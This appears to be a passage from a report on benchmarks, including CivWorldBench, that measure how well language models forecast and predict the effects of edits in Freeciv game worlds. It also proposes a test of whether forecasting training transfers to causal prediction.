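Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the nine, did much worse in a separate trial. Its Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the prompt contained a meaningless condition. When the prompt described the switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. The model clearly responded to the content of the change, but in a way that made its forecasts worse. Lee, Merrill and Karger present these trials as demonstrations, so the differences between models don't mean much yet.

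The games also contain sudden breaks such as wars and conquests. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) points out that a model can do well by extending a game's regularities and then fail by relying on them too much. At the longest horizons, about half the civilisations' treasuries ended below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts, where only a tenth should have. The economists' regressions had much the same problem.

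A larger benchmark tests causes more thoroughly. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran 475 Freeciv worlds and asked eleven language models for three things: ordinary forecasts, guesses about hidden facts such as a rival's aggressiveness, and the effects of edits to the game. For each edit they also ran an unedited copy and one with an irrelevant edit. Their score for predicted effects is:

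1 − (total error in the predicted effects)/(total size of the real effects)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that always predicts no effect scores 0. If an edit gives a civilisation two extra cities and the model predicts five, the score is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5.

Most models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. But in the main setting, nine of the eleven scored below −0.3 for predicting the size of effects, so predicting no effect every time would have been more accurate. The models changed their forecasts about as much after irrelevant edits as after real ones. GPT-4's exaggerated survey effects could have a similar cause, since a prompt that mentions a change may lead a model to predict that the change matters.

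Models that were good at ordinary forecasts were not consistently good at inferring hidden facts or predicting the effects of edits. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can forecast accurately without comparable causal knowledge. However, a model's combined score on all three tasks tracked its rank on real-world forecasting leaderboards more closely than a general measure of capability did, so the skills are probably related.

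Neither benchmark has tested whether forecasting training improves causal predictions. A good first test would compare OpenForecaster with Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from, because the news questions used in training contained nothing about Freeciv. If OpenForecaster predicted the effects of edits better, and not just by giving smaller, more cautious estimates, that would be transfer to an unfamiliar world.

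The *CivWorldBench* results also suggest that giving models written information about the game is a cheaper remedy than training. GPT-5.6 Sol, with tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, scored 0.13 on effect size. Even a forecaster with complete knowledge of the game would score only about 0.39, because chance events differ between the copies. Study notes alone raised a smaller Qwen model's score by 0.24. Much of what these models lacked was knowledge of how this particular world works, and they could use that knowledge once they had it in writing.
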